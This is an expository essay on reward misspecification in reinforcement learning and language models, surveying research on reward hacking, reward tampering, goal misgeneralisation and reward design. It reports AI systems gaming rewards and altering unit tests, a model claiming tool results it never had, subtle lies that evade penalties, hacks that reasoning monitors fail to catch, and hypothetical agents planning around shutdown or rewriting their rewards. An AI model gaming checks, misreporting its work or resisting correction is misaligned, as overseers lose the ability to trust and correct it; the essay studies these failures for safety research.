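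The theorem assumes that resources are scarce and that the agent can move them from any attribute to any other. Many improvements don't take resources from another attribute. When the electricity agent split its shipment over two lines, it reduced the losses and took nothing from the town. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises to the limit and that nobody changes the reward before then, so the fourth and fifth conditions hold by assumption.

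Dropping those assumptions suggests two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but the agent may have little left to do. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to raise revenue and engagement together, so the system achieves nothing. Keeping an attribute constant is also hard when nobody has listed it.

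The other remedy is for the designer to update the reward regularly, each time rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example these are revenue and engagement, and when all four numbers reach 5 the designer should stop or choose other attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and does not hinder the designer from making them. If the agent may waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees safety.

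Real recommendation systems have had similar problems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier work reporting that YouTube overemphasised watch time and so made users less satisfied.

### More capable agents and sudden shifts

An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward only if it finds the flaw during training. Pan and colleagues tested whether stronger agents find more flaws. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the shooting game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest a hundred to ten thousand times as big as the smallest. They then compared the return under the written reward with the return under the intended one.

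With five of the nine rewards, the intended return fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

In a motorway simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, cars rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramp. Only the larger networks learned to do this. The small ones slowed the traffic slightly so that cars could merge.

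The kind of mistake in the reward seems to have made a difference:

| Mistake | Rewards tested | Intended return fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity for the same idea | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the model of rewards that omit something that matters. A badly weighted reward still includes everything that matters, so the agent loses some reward when it sacrifices any of it.

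Model size was one of several measures of capability. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the return under the written reward about the same but lowered the return under the intended reward. In Riverraid, larger networks caused no observed harm, but longer training on one reward first raised the intended score and then reduced it. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level, which scored well because the reward was for surviving without shooting.

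Some of the damage depends on what the researchers counted as the intended reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The intended return fell because it included a political penalty for restricting people before they could see the danger. In the insulin simulation, larger networks made dangerous episodes less likely but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used more than that per visit prevented, but a patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer them.

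Choosing a written reward that usually agreed with the intended one gave little protection against reward hacking. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases studied, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, so a designer who checked it early would have been too optimistic.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without using the intended reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector gave a harmful policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, so random guessing would get 50%. Their three detectors got between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

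The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis for why hacking gets worse under stronger training. A reward has to give the same number to many different behaviours. If it checks only the final answer, for example, a valid proof and an invented argument earn the same. Stronger training pushes a model towards whichever is easier to produce. It also leads the model to produce outputs unlike any that the designers used to build the reward, and for these a high score no longer indicates quality. The hypothesis matches the middle of the recommendation example, where reward and value rise together and then diverge.

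Recent results on language models don't show reward exploitation simply rising with capability. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on a faulty coding reward. The smaller model exploited it in 67% of its answers, and the larger, with six times as many parameters, did so in 61%. Goodhart Labs likewise caught Claude Fable 5.2 cheating less often than Opus 5.5 on its benchmark. But developers change their training methods between releases, so comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of capability the way Pan and colleagues' experiment did.

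### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a reward needs if the agent maximising it understands its environment perfectly. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as whether a disease is cured, not rewards for particular actions, such as copying what a doctor does.

In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others. The agent can reach only a few of the outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which, so the reward has to identify safe ones for a great many contingencies. Let p be the chance that the agent can reach a given outcome, q the share of outcomes that are safe, and v the probability of a safe result that the designer requires. The reward must then contain at least

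(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

If p is one in a million, q is one in a thousand and v is 0.5, the bracket is about 4 and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which many designers could supply. Marklund and colleagues get an impossible amount because they suppose describing one safe outcome, such as the whole future record of a program's use, might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of them.

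The conclusion therefore depends on how rare and patternless the safe outcomes are. If a short rule such as "keep every home supplied and every safety threshold unchanged" separated most safe outcomes from unsafe ones, the designer would have to specify far less. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that this barely reduces how much the designer must specify. But the groups are still independent, so the model doesn't allow for a rule that covers many of them.

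Their model also implies that incompetent agents are safe. A robot with random settings falls over, and a coding agent that acts at random is very unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone cause a national blackout. They prove that an agent trained on a reward with very little information can still do better than one that has learned nothing, as long as the designer limits how hard it optimises that reward. The designer can do this by stopping training early or by penalising departures from a reference policy, but both methods also limit how much good the agent can do.

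### Changing the process that produces the reward

*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without tampering, because it earned its points under the game's rules. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An electricity agent would tamper with the function by editing the code that deducts points, and with the inputs by altering a meter so that the code receives a false reading.

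Tampering makes a fault harder to correct. If an agent alters the meters, its return rises, and so does every performance measure that relies on the same meters. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the agent changes the simulator the company uses to check its work. Grid2Op's protected contest score guards against a simple form of tampering.

A penalty for tampering, or for dishonesty in general, falls only on what the program detects, as Byrnes points out about lying in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 if the lie is detected. A crude lie that the program detects nine times out of ten earns 1 − 9 = −8 points on average. A subtle lie that it detects one time in twenty earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and honesty earns 0. Training therefore suppresses the crude lies and strengthens the subtle ones, while the number of detected lies falls.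 Any penalty above 20 points would make honesty the better choice in this example, but no penalty is large enough to deter a lie that the program never detects.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes describes the usual debugging loop, in which developers train an agent, judge its behaviour and adjust its reward. He thinks this will keep working for some time, but expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would plan around being switched off as it would any other obstacle, and might behave well until its designers could no longer stop it. Earlier failures might serve as a warning, but Byrnes fears that developers would patch them and believe they had solved the problem.

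### Whether an agent has to want its reward

Alex Turner objects that a reward strengthens behaviour and need not become the agent's goal. Most of the argument still holds, because the five conditions concern what the agent does. For example, a policy-gradient agent that has learned to ship nothing leaves the town dark whether or not its goal is to earn points.

The objection is stronger against predictions of tampering. An agent that wants reward for its own sake has a reason to alter a meter the first time it can. But if training has only strengthened particular routines, such as switching lines when they get hot, an agent that never touched a meter in training has no routine for altering one. In that case, designers can learn a good deal about an agent's behaviour from what training has rewarded.

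An agent can learn the wrong aim, and so be dangerous, even when its reward is perfectly correct. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The corridor robot that trained with C as the only lit square may have learned to go to the light. If so, it will stay at A when someone later lights A instead, although the reward function never gave a point for that.

Byrnes explains how this can happen in an agent that plans ahead. Such an agent judges a plan by its value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the value function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ widely in new situations, which an inventive agent will think of. Normally the next reward corrects the error, but if the plan is to copy itself to another computer or to rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late.

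His clearest examples involve people. Many refuse to try an addictive drug, though it would be intensely rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to suit their aims. An artificial agent might do the same, so even one that doesn't care about reward could have a reason to tamper with it, which is to stop further training from changing what it wants.

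An error in the reward could cancel an opposite error in the agent's learning, but Byrnes considers this unlikely. He is concerned with future agents that learn mainly from rewards, and he doesn't fully apply his argument to current language models. These models learn most of their behaviour by imitating human text, so he takes their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are actually kind.

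### When cheating on tests leads to other misconduct

In these arguments, a faulty reward produces the behaviour it favours. Some experiments have examined whether it also changes how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming problems. One copy's grader failed to notice when the model altered the *unit tests*, short programs that check whether code works. By the end of training, this copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy, which had a stricter grader, hardly ever tried to cheat.

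The researchers then asked both copies 44 questions unrelated to the training, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, and looked for answers that were malicious or promoted crime. Both scored 0%, so by this measure, learning to cheat on tests had not spread to other kinds of bad behaviour.

Subtler tests gave a different result. One used questions that the model could answer only with tools it didn't have, to see whether it would confidently make up an answer. Another gave it the chance to remove a safety check while making a program more efficient. The copy that had learned to cheat did both more often than the copy trained with the strict grader. It made up answers more often as training went on, while the other copy became more honest. In a third test, on events after the models' training data ended, the cheating copy was no worse.

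OpenAI's GPT-4o's scores rose on all three tests after it was trained on 6,000 invented examples of cheating on code. It too scored 0% on the main questions, but a pattern in its internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" had become stronger. They suggest such patterns could serve as an early warning.

The danger depends on which behaviour is rewarded. When the same researchers rewarded o3-mini for giving wrong advice about health, law or car repairs, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Rewarding the alteration of unit tests had a milder effect, perhaps because altering a test is closer to taking a shortcut than to harming somebody.

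A stricter grader prevented the cheating. The researchers found that further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the malicious answers from a model already trained on insecure code. This remedy may not work on the o3-mini copy, which gave no malicious answers.

According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, outside testers found the same behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which claimed results that would have required tools it lacked. The testers suggested that reward hacking, and rewards based only on outcomes, were part of the cause. The o3-mini experiment makes this more plausible, because changing only the grader changed how often the model made up answers. It doesn't establish the cause in o3, whose training differed in many ways. To do that, OpenAI would need to run a similar comparison between two copies of o3.

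When a reader raised o3's dishonesty, Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies could fix with existing methods. He argued that if a model can learn that correct answers are good, it can learn, in the same way, that flagrant cheating is bad.

### Reading a model's reasoning

If a reasoning model wrote "I will break the word limit because that earns points", its designers could find the fault before the model did any damage. Yan and Hewitt tested whether models reveal a faulty reward in this way. They used three tasks, each with an intended reward and a faulty one:

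| Task | Intended reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | For staying within the limit | For exceeding it |
| Compare two answers that people liked equally | For equal scores | For favouring the answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude |
| Write a program | For passing all ten tests | For passing some tests but not all |

Three models trained on each version of each task, with identical prompts. The models that trained on the faulty rewards ended up hacking in 87% of their answers on average. The others did so in 5%, all on the programming task, where an honest but imperfect program also passes only some tests.

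A second language model then read the reasoning to judge whether the first was pursuing the stated task, but caught only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote three times as much. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor caught somewhat more hacks on these two tasks but no more on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

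This result fits Turner's view that a reward can strengthen behaviour without becoming a stated aim. The prompts described the task but not the reward, so the models discussed the task. The result can't settle the question, though, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what determines its answer.

The faulty rewards were unusually blatant because they contradicted the instructions. To test whether that mattered, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward for long answers no longer contradicted the instructions. On average, the reasoning became no easier to monitor.

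The researchers' remedy is to work out what the reward favours and tell the model. During a first round of training, they collect answers and their rewards. A language model compares examples that scored very differently and writes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. They then train the original model again with this description in half of the prompts. In this second round, they teach the model to give the resulting reasoning and answers without seeing the description.

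The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks, and the reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The method requires no prior knowledge of the fault. It reveals a faulty reward but does not repair it, and the models still hacked in 79% of their answers. Most of the small decline came from one model on one task. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models with a correct reward, especially on the comparison task. A designer would use the method to find a fault, then fix the reward before training the model that people will use.

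### Rewards that adapt to their users

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton propose that the reward function should itself be learned. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Byrnes quotes at length, they expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, using measurements such as profits, exam results or energy consumption as rewards. They accept that no single measurement can make an agent do whatever its users want.

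One proposal is to have a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit each user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use this to adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning, and the system could correct a faulty reward as it learns.

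Silver has applied this to a thought experiment in which an agent told to make paperclips covers the world with them. An agent whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress as the paperclips piled up, and its reward would change. He adds that the idea still needs an enormous amount of research to make it safe.

In reply, Byrnes asks what a very capable agent would do to maximise each of these rewards. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on heart rate and exercise, the agent could force the user to train and prevent them from switching it off. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination leads to similar behaviour. Byrnes calls the range of choices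 a "100-dimensional snake pit". He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how its two levels of learning fit together.

The electricity agent illustrates both positions. If it leaves the town dark and the residents telephone to complain, the system can start rewarding supply, and the fault lasts an hour. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind. But if the blackout also cuts off the telephones, the complaints stop, and an agent that loses points only for complaints scores well during the blackout. It could learn to prolong blackouts because longer ones earned more reward, without any wish to deceive.

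Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support Silver and Sutton by showing that regular updates can turn an incomplete reward from harmful to useful. Marklund and colleagues also name continuous learning of people's preferences as a promising remedy, since their theorem covers only fixed rewards. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires an agent that acts slowly and doesn't interfere with the updates, and Byrnes doubts that a highly capable agent would refrain from interfering.

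Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would give an agent less reason to seize control of its feedback. Byrnes agrees, but objects that it would also leave the agent unable to carry out long plans, which is much of the appeal of the agents Silver and Sutton describe. He thinks a reward that produces a capable and well-meaning agent probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

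## Whether an intention can be written as one number

Researchers have argued mostly about whether a suitable reward exists, which is a separate question from whether anyone can write it. The best-known claim is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* of 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be described as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives (as quoted in Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*).

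For some tasks, a suitable reward clearly exists. If a designer has a list of the right action for every situation, a reward of 1 for following the list and 0 for anything else makes the listed policy optimal. But the designer has to know what the agent should do before writing the reward, so training adds little.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that although a squirrel can be described as maximising a single reward for survival, this description doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

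### Using each line once

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks there is no suitable *Markov reward*, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. No Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

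Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose an electricity agent ships power in hour 1 and again in hour 2, each time over line A or line B. The designer wants it to use each line once, in either order, to share the wear. The state records only the hour, so the reward function consists of four numbers:

| | Line A | Line B |
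|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | a₁ | b₁ |
| Hour 2 | a₂ | b₂ |

The two acceptable plans earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, so both pairs have the same total. If the acceptable plans earn 10 each, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. Discounting the second hour shrinks a₂ and b₂ by the same factor, so the two totals stay equal.

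The designer could settle for one order and reward line A in hour 1 and line B in hour 2. This works until line A is out of service in hour 1. The agent then has to use line B, and it still earns the reward for using line B in hour 2, so line B gets all the wear.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets probably don't resemble the tasks people care about, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a designer will meet the problem.

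Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either returns a matching reward or reports that none exists. But the designer has to list every acceptable policy, and a grid of 25 squares with four moves has more than a million billion deterministic policies. The designer also has to know the environment. They prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

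### Adding memory to the state

The two-line task becomes easy if the state also records which line the agent used in hour 1. The designer can then give 1 point for switching lines, so both acceptable plans earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0. If line A is out of service in hour 1, the agent uses it in hour 2.

The original state was enough to predict what the grid would do. The line used in hour 1 had no effect on hour 2, but it affected whether the designer would be satisfied. A state can therefore describe the environment completely and still leave out something the reward depends on.

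*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. The paper describes algorithms that let an agent learn what it has to remember. In *Reward Machines* (2020), the designer specifies the memory instead, as a small machine that changes state when certain events happen. The reward depends on the machine's state as well as the environment's. The machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. It could remember which line the agent used last, but it couldn't check whether the agent had used two lines equally often over arbitrarily long runs.

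Remembering the full history is rarely practical. After 20 choices between two lines there are over a million possible histories, and an agent would seldom see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. They acknowledge that their negative results depend on the Markov restriction, so the results are better evidence about what a designer can do without changing the state than about Sutton's hypothesis in general.

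### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a designer's preferences for a Markov reward to represent them. They start from preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. They prove that a suitable reward exists, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when five conditions hold:

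| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two prospects or call them equally good | "A blackout and an injured worker can't be compared" |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into A and B doesn't change which is better | A limit on the average shortfall |
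| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | "No saving is worth any chance of a blackout" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount | "Use each line once" |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and are enough to assign a number to every complete history. The fifth makes it possible to divide that number into rewards for single steps.

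Few people would defend circular preferences, but the other four conditions are open to dispute. Independence fails for some ordinary rules, such as a contract that allows an average shortfall of 2 MWh per step. Plan A loses 5 MWh as heat and leaves no shortfall, while plan B loses 1 MWh but leaves a shortfall of 4 MWh. Plan B breaks the contract, so A is better. But tossing a coin between them gives an average shortfall of 2 MWh and an average loss of 3 MWh. This meets the contract and loses less energy than plan A, so it is better than A. Independence rules this out, because it implies that replacing half of A with something worse can never improve it.

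Continuity is easier to defend. Anyone who switches on a power line accepts some chance of a blackout, so hardly anybody refuses every gamble that could end badly. Designers who say that safety comes first may just not know how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

Adding memory often fixes a failure of the fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If the designer penalises risk by subtracting more than 2 points per unit of variance, the agent does better by choosing the number it didn't receive, which makes the total always 1. The agent can learn this from a Markov reward only if the state records the first number.

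*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks that have several objectives, penalise risk, or concern what the agent could still do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. It concludes that the hypothesis is false, whereas Bowling and colleagues don't call it true or false. The papers disagree less about the mathematics than about how to interpret it. Someone who thinks that every reasonable goal satisfies the five conditions, if necessary after adding information to the state, can still accept the hypothesis.

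### Several rewards kept apart

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that maximising a reward could account for intelligence in general. It accepts that an agent may have several objectives, but suggests that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. In reply, Vamplew and colleagues proposed giving the agent a separate reward for each objective.

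One of their arguments is that weighted sums can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose a grid company can choose between three plans for the week:

| Plan | Points for savings | Points for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

If savings have weight w and reliability has weight 1 − w, plan Y always scores 4. Plan X scores 10w and plan Z scores 10(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 5. So no choice of w makes Y the best plan, although it is the only one that scores above zero on both savings and reliability.

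Tossing a coin to choose between X and Z averages 5 points on each objective, so Y is preferable only if every week has to be balanced. A designer who wants that can still use one number, for instance by setting the reward at the end of the week to the lower of the two scores. Plan Y then earns 4 and the others earn 0. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums, but not against single rewards in general.

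The practical arguments for keeping rewards separate are stronger. An agent that learns from separate rewards can prepare policies for several sets of priorities and switch between them when the priorities change. After a bad outcome, its owners can see which objective it gave up and for what. The agent still has to choose one policy, so somebody has to rank the combinations of rewards. But people can do this after seeing what is achievable, which is easier than choosing the right weights in advance.

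Designers can only give a separate reward to an objective they have thought of. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, software agents that trade household solar power find that bluffing in the market raises their reward. A separate reward for honest bidding would make the trade-off visible, but the designers would first have to realise that bluffing was possible.

### Meeting demand as a condition

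Designers can also keep objectives separate by having the agent maximise one reward and treating the other objectives as constraints. The electricity agent that learned to ship nothing could instead minimise losses subject to meeting the town's demand. If the town needs 95 MWh, shipments of 0 and 50 MWh break the constraint. Shipments of 100 and 200 MWh satisfy it but lose 5 and 20 MWh, so the best choice is 100. With this constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points an undelivered MWh is worth.

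Standard learning algorithms accept only a reward, so designers often replace the constraint with a penalty. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per MWh lost as heat and w points per MWh of unmet demand:

| Shipped | Lost | Unmet | Score at w = 0.02 | Score at w = 0.05 | Score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95 | −1.90 | −4.75 | −9.50 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 46.25 | −2.18 | −3.56 | −5.88 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | −5.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

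The agent ships nothing at the lowest weight, half the supply at the middle weight, and the full supply at the highest. Any weight above about 0.081 leads to the same choice as the constraint.

This threshold depends on what amounts the agent can ship and how much the town needs. If the agent can ship any amount, it stops when delivering another MWh would add more in losses than it saves in penalties. At w = 0.1 it ships only 91 MWh and leaves the town 8 MWh short, and the weight has to reach about 0.111 before it meets demand in full. If the town needs 180 MWh on a cold day, the weight has to be at least 0.25, because losses rise with the square of the shipment. An agent with a weight of 0.15 would meet demand in mild weather but leave the town 58 MWh short in the cold.

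A very high weight can do harm when demand is uncertain, although it does none in this calculation. Suppose the agent must choose between shipping 100 and 200 MWh before it knows the demand, which is 95 MWh on 99 days out of 100 and 180 MWh on the remaining day. Shipping 100 leaves a shortfall of 85 MWh on the high-demand day, which reduces the expected score by 0.85w. Shipping 200 loses an extra 15 MWh every day, but the agent will always choose it once w exceeds about 17.6. A high weight can also keep the agent from learning to reduce losses, because the shortfall penalties are so much larger.

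Sometimes no fixed weight works. Szepesvári gives an example with one state and two actions that one can picture as a water pump. The pump has to run at least half the time, and each hour of running wastes 5 MWh. If the agent earns less than 5 points per hour of running, it never runs the pump, and if it earns more than 5, it always does. At exactly 5, every policy has the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

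His remedy is to adjust the weight throughout training, raising it while the agent breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. In his simulation, the agent settled on running half the time when the weight changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between always running and never running when the policy changed faster.

### Penalties in a power-flow study

*Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) compared penalty designs on two simulated grids. In the voltage task, the agent adjusted five generators to reduce losses and some related costs. In the dispatch task, it looked for the cheapest output of 42 generators. Both tasks had limits on voltages, line loads and exchanges with the outside grid.

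One design added the cost and a penalty for broken limits together, as in the table above. Wolgast and Nieße tried it with a basic penalty weight and with one ten times as high. The other design counted the cost only when the agent respected every limit, and otherwise gave it just the penalty. This design needs a bonus for respecting the limits, because without one an agent that fell 1 MWh short of demand might score −1, while an agent that met demand but lost 5 MWh would score −5. They set the bonus from the costs of 1,000 random actions, using either the average cost or the worst.

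Across ten training runs of each version, the basic weight gave the lowest costs and the most broken limits in both tasks. In the voltage task, about 1.2% of its solutions broke a limit. The bonus based on the worst cost gave the fewest broken limits and the highest costs. It also made training unstable. In the dispatch task, two of its ten agents broke limits in 26% and 69% of cases.

Which of the two middle options did better depended on the task. In the voltage task, the tenfold weight beat the average bonus on both costs and limits. In the dispatch task, the two broke limits about equally often, in 0.126% and 0.097% of cases, but the average bonus gave clearly lower costs. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this difference to how the objectives relate. In the voltage task, cheap solutions also tend to stay within the limits, so the agent can improve both together. In the dispatch task, cheap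 solutions tend to break the limits, and an agent with a simple penalty sacrifices whichever objective has less weight.

None of the designs eliminated violations. At a violation rate of 0.1%, an agent that made a decision every five minutes would break a limit about twice a week. Wolgast and Nieße leave open whether penalties are the right way to teach an agent to respect limits.

### Penalising the rug

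Osei tested a similar penalty against reward hacking, using the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug. Osei kept the faulty sensor reward but subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a patch improved the sensor reading by only 1, so the robot no longer gained by covering dirt.

The penalised robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches, while the original delivered none. Both ended with the same sensor score, so the improvement would not have been visible from that score alone.

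Besides the added penalty, the new robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards the original robot's. This suggests that the penalty removed the reason to cheat, while the robot learned what to do instead from the demonstrations. The result comes from a single room layout.

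Osei calls the method constrained, but a fixed penalty only discourages cheating. The paper does prove that if the program allowed at most K penalised events, deliveries could never fall more than K below the total gain in sensor reward, because in this environment that gain always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. Osei hasn't yet trained a robot under such a limit, and a robot that did nothing would also satisfy it, with no deliveries and no sensor gain.

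The same equation shows that the penalised robot still incurred one penalty, because it gained 3 points from the sensor and delivered only two patches. It covered nothing, so it must have been holding a third patch when time ran out, although Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt. The state may have contributed, because it records the room, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time. The robot therefore can't tell when the final penalty is due.

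### When the constraint is wrong

Designers can make mistakes in a constraint just as they can in a reward. Osei wrote the penalty after working out how the robot could cheat. The equation holds because there are only three ways to remove dirt from the sensor's view: covering it, delivering it, or picking it up and keeping it. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, it would gain sensor reward without a penalty.

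The electricity constraint has a similar gap. If the rule is to meet the demand of every connected home, an agent that can disconnect homes may reduce demand to zero by disconnecting them all. This satisfies the constraint and loses no energy, but it again leaves the town without power.

But a constraint on the right quantity tends to do limited damage if it is slightly inaccurate. Suppose the meter reads 2% too high. Because every MWh shipped adds to its losses, an agent that minimises losses will ship just enough for the meter to show 95 MWh, and the town will receive about 93. A designer who knows roughly how accurate the meter is can set the limit a little higher. Setting a penalty weight slightly too low can have a much larger effect, as in the pump example, where a change from 5.1 points to 4.9 switches the pump off for good.

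A constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. If a storm damages the line so that it can carry only 50 MWh, no shipment meets the town's demand. Under the constraint alone, shipping 50 MWh and shipping nothing are equal failures, whereas even a modest penalty for unmet demand favours shipping 50. The designer needs a rule for such cases, such as coming as close to the limit as possible. Checking in advance whether any policy can satisfy all the constraints is usually manageable if the agent may randomise its choices. Szepesvári shows that if the choices must be deterministic, the check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

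## Writing and testing a reward in practice

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a simple task. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the performance measure is the number of steps without hunger. Participants had an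 hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise describes this task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added something, such as points for not being thirsty. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when the food and water were close together, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to describe the task.

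One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, which they reasoned was the best state, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty, which they considered the worst. They gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking there if it never gets thirsty on the way, earns about 10 eating before thirst returns, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. If the agent stays at the water and is thirsty one step in ten, it earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 a step.

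The participant had ranked the four conditions sensibly but hadn't considered how the points add up over a trip. Most of the others did the same. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of them weighed how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

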